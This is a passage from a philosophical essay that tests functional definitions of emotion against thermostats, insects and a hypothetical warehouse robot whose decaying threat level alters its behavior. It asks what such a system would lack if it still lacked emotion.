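This is correct, but each condition in a conjunction should exclude something the others don't. Scalability and persistence exclude no device in the first table that generalization doesn't also exclude. Scalability would exclude the building with an alarm level, because its doors lock at any level above zero, but an engineer could change that by making the response graded.

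Adolphs and Andler require most of their features, so the result depends on how the features are counted. If the conditions are the four primitives and global modulation, a heater with a leaky store clearly meets two of the five. If someone divides persistence into "outlasts the stimulus", "builds up with repetition" and "fades gradually", the same heater meets four of seven, a majority. Such a rule needs some way to avoid counting one mechanism several times.

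### Are insects small robots?

Anderson and Adolphs answered the view that insects are little robots by saying that an insect with a central emotion state isn't one. If disturbing the suspected state changes several responses together, the insect is more than a collection of independent reflexes, and the reply doesn't beg the question on that point.

The critic may instead have meant that the central state is itself made of feedback loops. Anderson and Adolphs can hardly rule this out, because their own model of a central state is the fruit fly's daily clock, which they describe as a negative-feedback network. A system can therefore have a central state and still consist of feedback loops.

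They must then be using "robot" to mean a system with no central emotion state, rather than a machine. In that sense, "insects with central emotion states are not robots" is true but gives the critic no new information. The same argument would show that a heater isn't a mere appliance if someone decided to call its accumulated error a central emotion state. The reply assumes what it should show, that a central state with the primitives is an emotion. To answer the critic, they would have to point to something the insect's state does that the heater's doesn't. The finding that flies avoided a neutral object after puffs of air is a better answer than the definition.

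### A device built to pass

Suppose an engineer who has read the whole debate builds a robot that inspects pipes in a warehouse. It must finish its rounds, keep its battery charged and avoid damage, but often can't do all three at once. Each collision adds 1 to a threat level that fades with a time constant of 10 minutes, so after three collisions in quick succession the level stays above 1 for about 11 minutes.

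While the level is high, the robot drives more slowly, scans more often, learns faster from mistakes, keeps more battery in reserve and rejects unfamiliar jobs. It also treats ambiguous sounds as approaching vehicles. Its wheels, cameras, warning lights and planning system normally run separately, but they change together when it classifies something as a threat to its goals. A monitoring loop compares its progress with an expected rate and produces positive and negative signals.

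The robot also learns, so if a particular hum regularly comes before a collision, the hum alone raises the threat level. It can learn to turn left, turn right or flash a lamp to make a vehicle stop, whichever works. It stores each episode and how well it went, and it updates the value of a charging point only after using it in its present condition. It stops when its battery is empty.

The robot can be built from parts within the reach of ordinary engineering, and it passes every functional threshold in the table. It also meets the requirements of Rolls and of Dickinson and Balleine if one ignores the word "animal".

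Adolphs and Andler should accept that the system has emotions, since they think robots could in principle have them and that a state can get its function from design. Anderson and Adolphs would probably want to reset the threat level to see whether all its effects disappeared together, which they would. Petersen would welcome the result, and Borotschnig would call it emotion-like control.

LeDoux could grant the robot something like a global organismic state and still deny that it was afraid. Barrett would presumably say that the engineer had built a machine to fit a stipulated definition, and that calling its threat level "fear" was an interpretation by the people watching. Moss would point out that the robot has no children, rivals or reputation, so any emotions it had would be unlike ours. Block's example of the nation suggests he would see the robot as another case of liberalism, at least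 if having an emotion means feeling something.

People who say the robot is just following its program have to say what it lacks. If their answer is that it isn't alive, they need to explain why life matters to emotion when the robot has the same state, with the same effects, without it. If their answer is that it feels nothing, they are using awareness as their threshold, and they would have to suspend judgement about the fly too, because the experiments on flies have measured only the kinds of things this robot also does.
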